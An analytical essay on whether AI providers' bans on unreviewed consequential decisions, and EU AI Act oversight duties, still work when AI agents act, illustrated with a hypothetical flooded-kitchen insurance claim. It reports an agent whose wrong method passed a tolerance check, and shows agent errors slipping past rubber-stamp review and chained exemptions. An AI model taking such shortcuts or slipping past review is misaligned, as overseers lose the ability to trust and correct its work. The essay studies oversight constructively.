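# Whether bans on unsupervised AI decisions can survive AI agents

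## Human review, and what changes when software acts

Companies that sell access to large AI models have a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the model. Much of the list is predictable (weapons, fraud, child abuse), but one condition affects ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as insurance, credit, housing and employment "without human review", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to check the model's recommendation before it takes effect. Both rules cover consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's health, rights, money, work, housing, education or access to services. These include turning down a mortgage application but not recommending a film.

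Both companies also sell agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a user, plans the steps and carries them out using tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. It can book a flight to Lisbon, for example, rather than just describe the options. In February, OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, which lets businesses build "AI coworkers" that plan and act across a company's systems. The American insurer State Farm was among the first to adopt it. The German insurer Allianz announced in January 2026 that it was developing agents with Anthropic for work such as motor and health claims. In October, Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, an assistant that picks out which tasks deserve attention. Anthropic conceded that the assistant can pick wrongly, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026).

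Customers buy these products largely because nobody has to approve each step, which makes the review condition awkward. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh describe how an agent loses much of its practical value if someone must check its every action, but oversight becomes a formality if the user can see or control too little.

### One claim, handled two ways

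Suppose a homeowner's kitchen floods and she claims for the floor. In an older claims office, a scoring program takes a few fields from her form, such as the amount claimed and the number of earlier claims, and returns a single fraud risk score, say 0.82. A clerk reads the file and the score, then decides the claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes overseeing such tools as checking a single output. This was never easy, since the techniques that made the scores more accurate also made them harder to explain. But it was clear when the clerk should review the claim, which was after the program returned the score and before the office wrote to the homeowner.

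Now give the same claim to an agent, with the goal of settling it under the policy.

1. The agent reads the form and the photographs and notes what happened. It writes "gradual leak" where a careful adjuster would have written "burst pipe".
2. It requests records, including a plumber's report and her earlier claims. It does not request the water company's log of a pressure surge in her street.
3. It judges coverage. Her policy pays for sudden damage and excludes slow damage.
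4. It writes to her with a provisional view and asks for further proof within fourteen days.
5. It releases the payment or refuses it, and closes the file.

The decision is formally made at step 5, but it was mostly settled by step 2, after two words had gone into a note and the agent had skipped the one record that could have corrected them. A reviewer at the end sees a file in which everything agrees. A reviewer at step 3 can check the policy wording but still relies on the note's description of the leak. To catch the mistake where it arose, someone has to look at the photographs, which is close to handling the claim by hand. The claim can also end without a refusal if the homeowner cannot find a plumber within fourteen days and gives up, and the agent closes the file as withdrawn.

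The spread can begin before a claim exists. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) describes a telephone assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that the American insurer Travelers uses for car damage. Travelers said the assistant helps callers, among other things, to "make an informed decision about filing a claim". That may help callers, but if one decides against filing, there is no claim for a human to review.

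The title of Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, states a rule that some in the insurance industry have for keeping people in charge. The rule suits the scoring tool. It is harder to apply to the flooded kitchen claim, because reading a form and requesting records are clearly tasks, yet together they almost determined the result.

Allianz already runs a system like this. Since July 2025, its Project Nemo has handled Australian claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of an AUD 250 claim that passes through seven agents. A planner starts the process, and a cyber agent looks after data security. Others verify coverage, match the claim to a weather event, check for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarizes the agents' decisions for an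 employee, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to this final review.

"By design, payout decisions are never automated," says Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive. A person does make the decision, but only after AI agents have assessed coverage, cause, fraud and amount, and that person reads a summary written by one of the agents. This is probably enough review for a claim for a fridge of spoiled food. Allianz is also exploring agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage, where a wrong word in a summary could cost the customer much more.

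### Goal, plan and execution

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The model first interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan, which connected tools then carry out. Either step can go wrong. An agent might plan badly by taking "settle this claim" to mean "close this file", or it might plan well but execute badly by opening last year's policy wording.

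The gap comes from a change in what people delegate. Someone who relies on an airbag or a sensor delegates an action, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, by which Passi and Singh mean the judgment about what procedure to follow. The scoring program in the old claims office had no such discretion, because it applied one formula to the same fields every time. The claims agent chooses which records to request, and may choose different ones next time.

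One case from their fieldwork shows that a correct answer can hide a faulty method. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used only the fly with the most labelled data. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's mean speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only when they reviewed the procedure.

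A claimant who receives the right sum through a bad method has little reason to complain. But the same shortcut will sometimes give other claimants the wrong sum, and a reviewer who checks only the sums will discover the problem late. The laboratory example is a single case from one laboratory, so it cannot show how often agents behave like this. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often, but still to fail. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than a poor one, because the people watching it relax.

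### Where the person stands

In the strict sense, human-in-the-loop means that nothing takes effect until a person approves it. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that at the IT services company Cognizant, employees must approve the transactions an agent initiates, using legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Cognizant is moving more of its processes to this model as its trust in the agents grows. The agents complete transactions alone, and the system, or sometimes a second agent, calls in a person when a transaction looks out of scope.

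In review after the fact, which comes later still, a person examines finished work and corrects what they still can. An insurer might reread fifty closed claims a month. That could expose a pattern of "gradual leak" entries, but by then the homeowner would have lived with her refusal for weeks. Reading back through the work is also laborious. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

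In practice, companies also use "human-in-the-loop" for the other kinds of oversight. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* defines it as designated people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene or correct outcomes, which is strictly human-on-the-loop. The difference matters because Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. The loose usage may be partly due to the phrase's mixed origins. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an act, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system.

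*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats the loop as a series of positions. A person may set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, watch the work or inspect the result, and sees different information from each position. Someone who approves a broad plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, and no one can occupy every position at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for people to approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action. For the claims agent, somebody has to pick the risky steps in advance. Step 5 is an obvious candidate, but they might overlook step 1, where the error arose, because it looks like clerical work.

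Even a well-placed reviewer can fail to review. Rubber-stamping is approval without examination, as when an adjuster with three hundred refusals to clear by five o'clock clicks through them. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, told TechTarget that companies say "human-in-the-loop" the way they say "sign this form", and that nobody reads the form. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An adjuster with this bias might open the file, see a photograph of a split pipe, and still sign the refusal because the machine's summary reads "gradual leak". More time might reduce rubber-stamping, but it would not obviously correct automation bias.

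### Approving actions and reviewing decisions

Two quite different activities go by the name of human approval, and arguments about agents often slide from one to the other.

A programmer's agent shows a permission prompt when it needs approval for a single action, such as running a command or deleting a file. The person who answers makes a technical judgment about whether the action will do damage and whether the user wants it. That person is normally the one who set the task, and is often the first to suffer if the answer is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such agents blur the line between user and overseer, and that people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue.

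An adjuster who reviews a decision on a homeowner's insurance claim has to judge whether the insurer owes the homeowner money. For the review to be meaningful rather than a formality, the adjuster needs knowledge of the policy, access to the evidence, the authority to reverse the result and enough time to use them. The homeowner has the most at stake but takes no part in the review.

The claims agent can require both. It may ask an employee in the IT department for permission to write to the payments database, and the employee may properly agree without knowing anything about the claim. An insurer could therefore log a human approval for every command its agent ran, even though nobody had considered the claim. An adjuster might also study the evidence carefully while the agent ran a thousand commands that no one saw. The two overlap at step 5, because releasing the money is both a technical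 action and the effect of the decision, and a single button may approve both. Evidence about programmers and their prompts is therefore only indirect evidence about claims adjusters.

### What review is for

The obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. If that is its only purpose, its value depends on how many it catches, and there is little reason to use a person who catches fewer than an automated check. The best places to look would be the early steps, where the facts enter the file, or a sample of closed cases large enough to show a pattern.

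Review can also give the person concerned a hearing. The homeowner may want to explain about the pipe to someone who can change the outcome, even if the agent is right more often than the adjuster. The hearing has to come after she knows what the insurer proposes and before it is too late to matter, which in her case means between steps 4 and 5. Allianz partly provides for this in its pet insurance business, where customers can always reach a person.

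A signature identifies someone who must answer for the refusal, which may make the signatory more careful but may also just supply someone to blame. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis that warns of the overseer becoming a "liability sponge". An adjuster who signs at step 5 has five minutes and a summary, and has never spoken to the homeowner. They would struggle to find the mistake in the photographs, but could be blamed for it because their name is on the refusal.

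## What AI companies forbid and what they sell

The adjuster who signs the refusal works under several sets of rules, starting with the contract for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote the relevant part of their contracts in autumn 2026. OpenAI's new wording took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's is dated 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. OpenAI widened the range of steps that need a human, while Anthropic described the human in more detail but exempted much of the work.

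### OpenAI's move from decisions to actions

In its October 2025 text, OpenAI barred the automation of "high-stakes decisions" without human review in thirteen areas, including insurance, credit, employment and medicine. The current clause replaces "decisions" with "actions", which OpenAI says include "decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or similarly important interests. The listed areas are now only examples, so the rule can also apply in fields that are not on the list.

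The new wording changes little for the scoring program in the old claims office, because that program only fed one decision. An agent does many things that nobody would ordinarily call a decision. At step 4, for example, the claims agent sends a letter giving the homeowner fourteen days to find more proof. The letter is not a decision, but it can end her claim. An insurer could have called it correspondence under the old wording, but under the new wording it looks like a step that materially affects her interests.

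The change may matter even more for agents that work on behalf of the person affected. Suppose a man asks an agent to complete and file his visa application, and the agent ticks the wrong box about an earlier refusal. The immigration office makes the decision, but the agent made the submission, and he may be denied the visa as a result. OpenAI's policy now names submissions and includes migration among its examples. The man could presumably act as the human reviewer himself, since nothing in the policy rules him out.

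OpenAI had already restricted some actions by its own consumer agent. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), it told users not to make automated decisions in sensitive domains "without human involvement", and separately told them not to automate actions such as stock trading, which involves no judgment about a person. OpenAI's changelog presents the 2026 wording as a clarification of the requirements for high-stakes uses. If so, "decisions" already covered letters and filings, though most people would not have read it that way.

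The clause is less clear about how early in a process it applies. The words "gradual leak" in the agent's note affected the homeowner at least as much as the final letter did. If writing them was a step that materially affected her, an adjuster has to check the note against the photographs, which leaves very little of the work automated. The neighbouring words, transactions and submissions, suggest a narrower reading, since both are things that leave the office. On that reading, the letter, the payment and the refusal need review, but the note does not. Neither reading covers the agent's failure to request the water company's log, because that was not an action.

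OpenAI also does not define "human review" or specify who must do it, what they must look at, whether they must be able to overturn the result, or whether they must act before the homeowner gets her letter. A trainee who clicks through summaries might qualify. A manager who rereads a sample of refusals a month later might too, although that would be a strained reading of "without human review".

OpenAI's rule on licensed advice has a similar weakness. In 2025 the rule barred providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It now bars customers from building or offering tools that give such advice to others, which makes it clearer that the rule does not apply to people asking about their own lawsuits. It still does not explain what involvement is appropriate.

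OpenAI may also grant partners exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The example it gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, where OpenAI's separate principles still call for human judgment in high-consequence settings. An insurer could also ask for an exception under this wording.

### Anthropic's qualified person

Anthropic defines the reviewer as a qualified person who has the training or experience to evaluate the output in the field concerned, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. That person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The review must happen before the advice reaches anyone who might rely on it, or before the customer uses it to implement a decision. The qualified person remains responsible for the result, and the customer must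 tell the individual concerned that AI helped to produce it.

Meaningful review takes competence, information, time and authority. Anthropic's policy explicitly requires competence and authority, but covers information and time only through the word "meaningfully". An experienced adjuster who can overturn the refusal, but has only three minutes and the agent's summary, meets every explicit requirement. Anthropic could fairly object that such a review is not meaningful, but the policy doesn't specify how many minutes would be enough.

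The rule applies to recommendations in eleven areas: legal matters, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to health care, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic lists the acts each area covers. Insurance includes pricing a policy, deciding a claim, and declining to renew. Employment includes hiring and also setting a worker's shifts, hours or pay. Criminal justice is not on the list because Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions there, even if a person reviews them.

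The rule covers recommendations as well as final decisions, so it applies to rankings. If an agent ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications, a qualified person must also review how the agent ranked the other 380. Anthropic does not specify whether the recruiter has to open those 380 files, sample them, or only check the criteria.

Anthropic's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) flatly prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about a person's creditworthiness, employability or eligibility for housing. It required review by a qualified professional only where a business gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. Neither rule mentioned insurance claims.

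In June 2024 Anthropic replaced the prohibition with a requirement that a qualified professional in the field review the content or decision before it became final. The requirement applied to "high-risk use cases", which covered credit, employment and housing as well as insurance (including claims processing), health care, legal guidance, academic testing and journalism. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* cites the elevated risk of harm as the reason for the new category. The change brought more fields under the rule, but it allowed lenders and employers to pursue uses that had been banned, provided they had this review.

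In August 2025 the company narrowed the rule so that human oversight and the other high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* records that this version took effect on 15 September 2025. But the clause still covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. This left it unclear whether the requirements applied to the claims agent. It directly affects an individual, but it works in a back office, and the homeowner might see only a letter from the insurer.

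The current policy applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a recommendation in one of the eleven areas, regardless of who sees the output, so it now covers the back-office agent. At the same time, Anthropic slightly relaxed the standard for the reviewer, from a "qualified professional in that field" to a person with suitable training or experience, and took journalism off the list.

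### What Anthropic exempts

Much of what the claims agent does falls under one of Anthropic's exemptions. The customer needs no reviewer for:

- internal drafting, research, summarization or analysis, as long as the result is not the recommendation that the customer finally delivers;
- carrying out a decision that a person has already made;
- following a fixed rule, formula or algorithm that leaves the model nothing to judge about the person;
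- four outcomes that are wholly favourable to the individual, where the law permits: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health care service, and granting or continuing a public benefit.

Steps 1 and 2 of the flooded kitchen claim look like internal research and summarization, so nobody has to check the note or the choice of records when the agent makes them. The coverage judgment at step 3 is a recommendation, and a qualified person must review it before the insurer refuses the claim or pays only part of it. A conscientious adjuster might open the photographs then, but the insurer has had no duty to check the note against them.

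The letter at step 4 is harder to classify because it gives a provisional view that the homeowner may well rely on but does not settle her claim. If she gives up and the agent closes the file as withdrawn, the insurer can argue that nobody determined anything.

An insurer could also combine exemptions. Suppose it adopts a rule to refuse every claim whose recorded cause is "gradual leak". One agent studies the photographs and records the cause, which the insurer treats as internal analysis. Another agent applies the rule, which requires no judgment. The homeowner receives a refusal that no person has reviewed, and the insurer can cite an exemption for each step. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the first agent exercised judgment about the homeowner when it recorded the cause, and that under this rule the recorded cause was the recommendation. But someone would first have to trace the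 refusal back to that record.

The exemption for favourable outcomes rests on the reasonable idea that a person whose claim succeeds has no refusal to contest. Anthropic keeps the exemption narrow. It excludes partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions, and its four cases do not include loans, jobs or tenancies. The policy gives no reason for leaving those out, but it is probably because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and hiring one candidate usually means turning down the others.

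It is hard to tell whether an outcome is wholly favourable, and in practice the agent's own valuation determines whether anyone checks it. Suppose a floor costs $6,000 to replace, but the agent values the damage at $4,000 and pays that. The insurer's records show a claim paid in full, although the homeowner received a reduced amount and the case should have gone to a reviewer.

Because only refusals take an adjuster's time, an insurer might let the agent pay small doubtful claims to save the cost of review. Claimants would benefit, perhaps at some expense to everyone who pays premiums.

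### A different test for machines

Anthropic does not require prior approval when its models control equipment that could injure someone, but a qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that works independently of the model. These rules cover, among other things, vehicles and robots in places where people may be present, machinery that can crush or strike, and devices that act on the human body.

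This is human-on-the-loop oversight, and it suits the setting. A warehouse robot would be useless if it had to wait for approval before every turn, and a person can halt a turn partway through, unlike a refusal letter. The independent limits also hold even if the observer looks away, but Anthropic's rule for recommendations has no equivalent. An insurer could build one, such as a control that stops an agent from closing any file while a photograph remains unopened, but the policy does not require it.

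An infusion pump that adjusts a patient's dose can fall under both rules. It acts on the body, so the equipment rule would let it run while a nurse watches. But adjusting a medication's dose is also on Anthropic's list of medical recommendations, which a qualified person must review beforehand. Anthropic does not explain which rule governs the pump. A cautious manufacturer would follow both and lose most of the benefit of automatic adjustment.

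Household devices are exempt if the worst they can cause is discomfort. Plans and commands are also exempt if a qualified person reviews them before the equipment carries them out.

### Supervision, oversight and responsibility elsewhere

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions in high-risk domains, including insurance, if they have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" and lack "human supervision". Supervision requires less than review, since a team leader who watches a dashboard of refusals and can stop the agent is supervising it even if nobody opens the homeowner's file. The rule covers only detrimental decisions, so it leaves out favourable ones, including the loans and job offers that Anthropic's rule covers. Google lists the clause among things that users must not do by "generating or distributing content", which describes text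 and pictures better than an agent that moves money.

Microsoft's rules began to cover actions about a year and a half before OpenAI's did. Its earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required "appropriate human oversight" only for decisions. Version 2.0 of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, from April 2025, requires it for decisions and actions in any application that may have a consequential impact on someone's finances, legal position, job prospects or rights. Microsoft also refers organisations to this code in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant.

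The rule is broad because it is tied to the application. A claims system may affect the homeowner's finances, so the customer must oversee the agent's note and record requests as well as the refusal. But the word "appropriate" lets the customer choose what kind of oversight to provide. Microsoft also has a section for systems that act with "limited to no human intervention", so it expects some customers to run agents whose steps nobody approves. Customers who build such systems must provide controls to monitor them, detect anomalies and intervene when appropriate, especially where an action is sensitive or irreversible.

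Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to its own and other companies' models. AWS (2025) requires customers who use them for consequential decisions to evaluate the risks and implement "appropriate human oversight", testing and other safeguards. Its examples of such decisions include lending, hiring, housing and medical diagnosis. Insurance is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, so the kitchen claim might still count. On its enterprise strategy blog, AWS presents human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and a third arrangement, "human-over-the-loop", as options to choose between according to how critical and complex the decisions are. An insurer that runs Claude through AWS must also follow Anthropic's own policy, which applies to customers who reach its models through cloud providers.

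Meta's terms emphasize customers' responsibility more than human review. In August 2026, less than a month after releasing the terms for its Model API, Meta revised them to make customers responsible for actions taken on their behalf as well as for the model's responses (ConductAtlas compares the two versions). The new terms also disclaim any warranty for those actions, "whether executed automatically or with manual (human) review", so an insurer that adds a reviewer may reduce its mistakes but still gets no warranty from Meta.

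Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3 and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* both prohibit discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in providing jobs, credit, housing and essential services. They also prohibit the unlicensed practice of a profession. These clauses apply whether or not a person reviewed the decision, so a lender that discriminates violates them even if an employee signed every refusal.

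The four clauses that mention a human and would apply to insurance lead to quite different results in the flooded kitchen example. The entries below are interpretations of the wording, and the companies might dispute some of them.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Note "gradual leak" | Arguable | Exempt as internal analysis | Not covered | Appropriate oversight |
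| 2. Request records | Probably not covered | Exempt as internal research | Not covered | Appropriate oversight |
| 3. Judge coverage | Review, if this counts as a decision | Review before anyone acts on it | Supervision, if it leads to refusal | Appropriate oversight |
| 4. Send provisional letter | Review | Arguable | Arguable | Appropriate oversight |
| 5. Pay in full | Review, if the stakes are high | Exempt as wholly favourable | Not covered | Appropriate oversight |
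| 5. Refuse | Review | Prior review by a qualified person | Supervision | Appropriate oversight |

OpenAI's clause has no exemption for decisions in the customer's favor. Read literally, it means a person should review a large payment to a homeowner, because the transaction materially affects the homeowner. An insurer using Claude could make the same payment without human review. Allianz's AUD 250 payment for spoiled food would probably fall outside OpenAI's clause because it is hardly high-stakes.

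### Selling agents for regulated work

None of these rules has kept the companies out of regulated fields. Anthropic's website lists financial services, health care and legal work among its "Solutions", in the same menu as AI agents. The menu also appears beneath the archived 2024 policy that required professional review in all three fields.

The policies leave such agents plenty to do. In health care, an agent under Anthropic's rules could approve coverage for a scan that a doctor has ordered, but would have to pass a proposed refusal to a qualified person. In lending, it could collect payslips and run the bank's fixed scoring formula, but if the model itself assesses the borrower, a person has to review even an approval. Hiring is the most restricted of the three. An agent may draft the advertisement and book the interviews, but a person has to review its work when it screens, ranks, advances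 or rejects a candidate. An employer could have an agent go through applications overnight, but a recruiter would have to review the results before any applicant heard back.

Sellers also advertise agents that pause to consult the user, which a buyer could easily mistake for review. Meta promotes Muse Spark 1.3 as a model for long agentic workflows that "works through messy or conflicting inputs, and asks for input when needed". The pitch is aimed mainly at programmers, but the same qualities would appeal to a claims office. If a claim includes a photograph of a split pipe and a form that mentions several days of damp, a model that resolves the conflict without asking anyone has decided the point on which coverage depends.

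This kind of pause also depends on the model to detect that it needs help. It would be useful when a policy number is missing, but in the kitchen claim the agent wrote "gradual leak" without detecting any conflict, so it would not have paused for an adjuster. Such pauses will tend to miss the model's confident mistakes, whereas Anthropic's review rule applies to a refusal however confident the model is.

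A permission prompt goes to whoever is running the agent, who is not always the qualified person Anthropic requires. Companies are also trying to cut down on prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which an automated reviewer answers many of them for the user.

### Who has to supply the reviewer

Strictly speaking, policy and product do not contradict each other. An insurer can buy an agent, let it gather records and pay claims, and have an adjuster review every refusal before it is issued. But the AI company supplies only the agent, so the insurer has to find and pay the adjuster and design the work so that the review is more than a formality.

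The contracts also place responsibility on the customer. Anthropic makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, people who build customised versions of ChatGPT are "solely responsible" for the actions they enable. AWS makes its customers responsible for "failures to take action" as well, which would cover the record that the claims agent never requested. But this does not make anyone check for such omissions.

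The duty to review decisions can pass from one company to the next. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers and accountants, hosts a copy of Anthropic's 2023 policy labelled "Exhibit F", apparently as an attachment to one of its own contracts. The *Acceptable use policy* of Writer, another AI vendor, sets additional requirements for high-risk uses of its services. An insurer could buy claims software from a vendor that rents a model through a cloud company, and each seller's terms could pass the review requirement on to the next buyer. Responsibility would end with the adjuster, because Anthropic holds the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of the decision.

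Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the October 2025 text, describes the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability for the tools' output. The firm pointed out that the tools would still answer legal and medical questions, and it advised organisations to supply professional oversight, staff training and disclaimers themselves. The note concerned licensed advice rather than agents, but companies that sell agents also leave oversight to the customer.

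Anthropic, at least, must have had some reason besides self-protection. If it had only wanted someone to blame, it could have used a bare clause like OpenAI's, without requiring review before the decision takes effect or denying the exemption to partial payments. There is also a good case for making the insurer do the reviewing, because it knows its policy wording, holds the licence and can telephone the homeowner. An AI company could hardly keep adjusters on hand for every customer.

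The case is weaker where good review depends on how the agent works. An adjuster would be more likely to catch "gradual leak" if the agent displayed the photograph beside the note, listed the records it had not requested, and waited before sending the letter. The company that builds the agent is often best placed to add these features, but none of the review clauses requires it to. Microsoft requires that autonomous systems be intelligible and have clear documentation of how they make decisions, but it puts that duty on the customer as well.

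An insurer whose agent's work is hard to review can pay for long reviews and lose much of the saving, or keep the adjuster but allow less time per file. OpenAI's wording does not rule out the shorter review. Anthropic's word "meaningfully" should rule out reviews below some length, but the policy sets no minimum, and the insurer will probably set one first, based on its budget.

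## What European law counts as human oversight

An insurer can avoid one AI company's review clause by buying from another, but it must still follow the law. In the European Union, two laws matter most for an agent that handles claims. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes about someone without human involvement.

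Only the GDPR restricts the agent in the flooded kitchen claim. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit high-risk uses in insurance to risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, and expressly exclude home insurance. To see what the AI Act requires, suppose instead that a public authority uses a similar agent for sickness benefit, a use the Commission does treat as high-risk. A man with a back injury applies in March. His doctor has written "fit for light work from June", but the agent's note leaves out "from June", and the agent proposes to refuse him.

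### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (in this example, the benefits authority).

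The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for faults. A caseworker who knows that the agent sometimes drops dates would check the doctor's letter for one.
- Stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires awareness, which a warning on the screen might provide, and not proof that the caseworker can resist the bias.
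- Interpret the output correctly. The caseworker should be able to tell whether "fit for light work" is the doctor's opinion or the agent's paraphrase.
- Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker must be able to set aside this man's refusal.
- Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

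A stop button suits a machine that could crush someone's hand, but the safe state for a benefits agent is less obvious. If the caseworker halts the agent after it has suspended the man's payments, he receives no money until somebody restarts the process.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests a more demanding way to deal with automation bias in its guide for companies. The provider would include a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes in a test environment, so that an authority can see which of its caseworkers notice. That seems worth the effort, because participants in an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre did not reliably correct discriminatory recommendations.

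Nothing on the list requires the caseworker to open the man's file. The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it generally does not require a person to approve each decision. The agent could send the refusal itself and still satisfy Article 14 if the caseworker could follow its work, reverse the refusal and stop the system, and if regulators accepted that level of oversight as proportionate to the risk.

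The Act does require prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a railway station against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such cameras, so the waiver could remove much of the rule's effect. But the rule shows that the legislators could write an approval requirement when they wanted one.

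AESIA would go further than the text. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends human-in-the-loop oversight, even when there are many actions to validate. It discourages reviewing fully automated actions afterwards, which it calls human-on-the-loop, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. In its example of a family aid system, an official examines the applications one by one and sets the amounts. In another, a doctor validates each dose that a smart insulin pump proposes. Its guide is not binding, and an authority elsewhere in Europe could reasonably choose lighter oversight.

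### Who does the overseeing

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Anthropic's contract requires much the same competence and authority of its qualified person, but it also requires that person to review a recommendation before anyone acts on it, which Article 26 does not.

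Prior review can still become compulsory indirectly. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions for the benefits agent require a caseworker to approve every refusal, the authority must arrange this. A provider that wants to sell agents has some reason to omit that requirement, but it must also show that its oversight measures are adequate for the risk.

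Article 26 otherwise leaves the authority free to organise its own resources for oversight, including how many files each caseworker handles. Meaningful review takes time, which the Act does not mention. "Necessary support" could include enough time, since a caseworker who must check 400 refusals in a morning is not well supported, but an authority could also read the phrase as meaning a help desk.

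McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained who the human in the loop is or how to enforce the duty of oversight. The first complaint is a little unfair, because the Act requires the deployer to choose someone and lists what that person needs. The second is harder to answer. McClune cites a report by 404 Media that several of the hundreds of contractors who grade answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. A caseworker assigned to review an AI's refusals could likewise leave the review to a second AI, and the authority would still have assigned a competent natural person, as Article 26 requires.

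Regulators would also struggle to test whether oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, when an overseer recognises automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. It is much easier for an authority to document that its caseworkers attended training than to show that one of them would have noticed the missing words "from June".

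Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The written assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version and notify the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority has enough staff, it can then compare the assessment with what caseworkers actually do.

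### A reviewer does not make a system low-risk

Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, a company cannot avoid these duties by promising that a person will make the final decision. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list, and human involvement "has no effect" on that, because adding a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Under the opposite rule, a provider could have escaped the duty to design for oversight merely by saying that someone would oversee the system.

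Human involvement can matter indirectly, because a provider can cite a person's role as evidence that the system's own task is limited enough for an exemption. The Act exempts a listed system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from past decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or behaviour.

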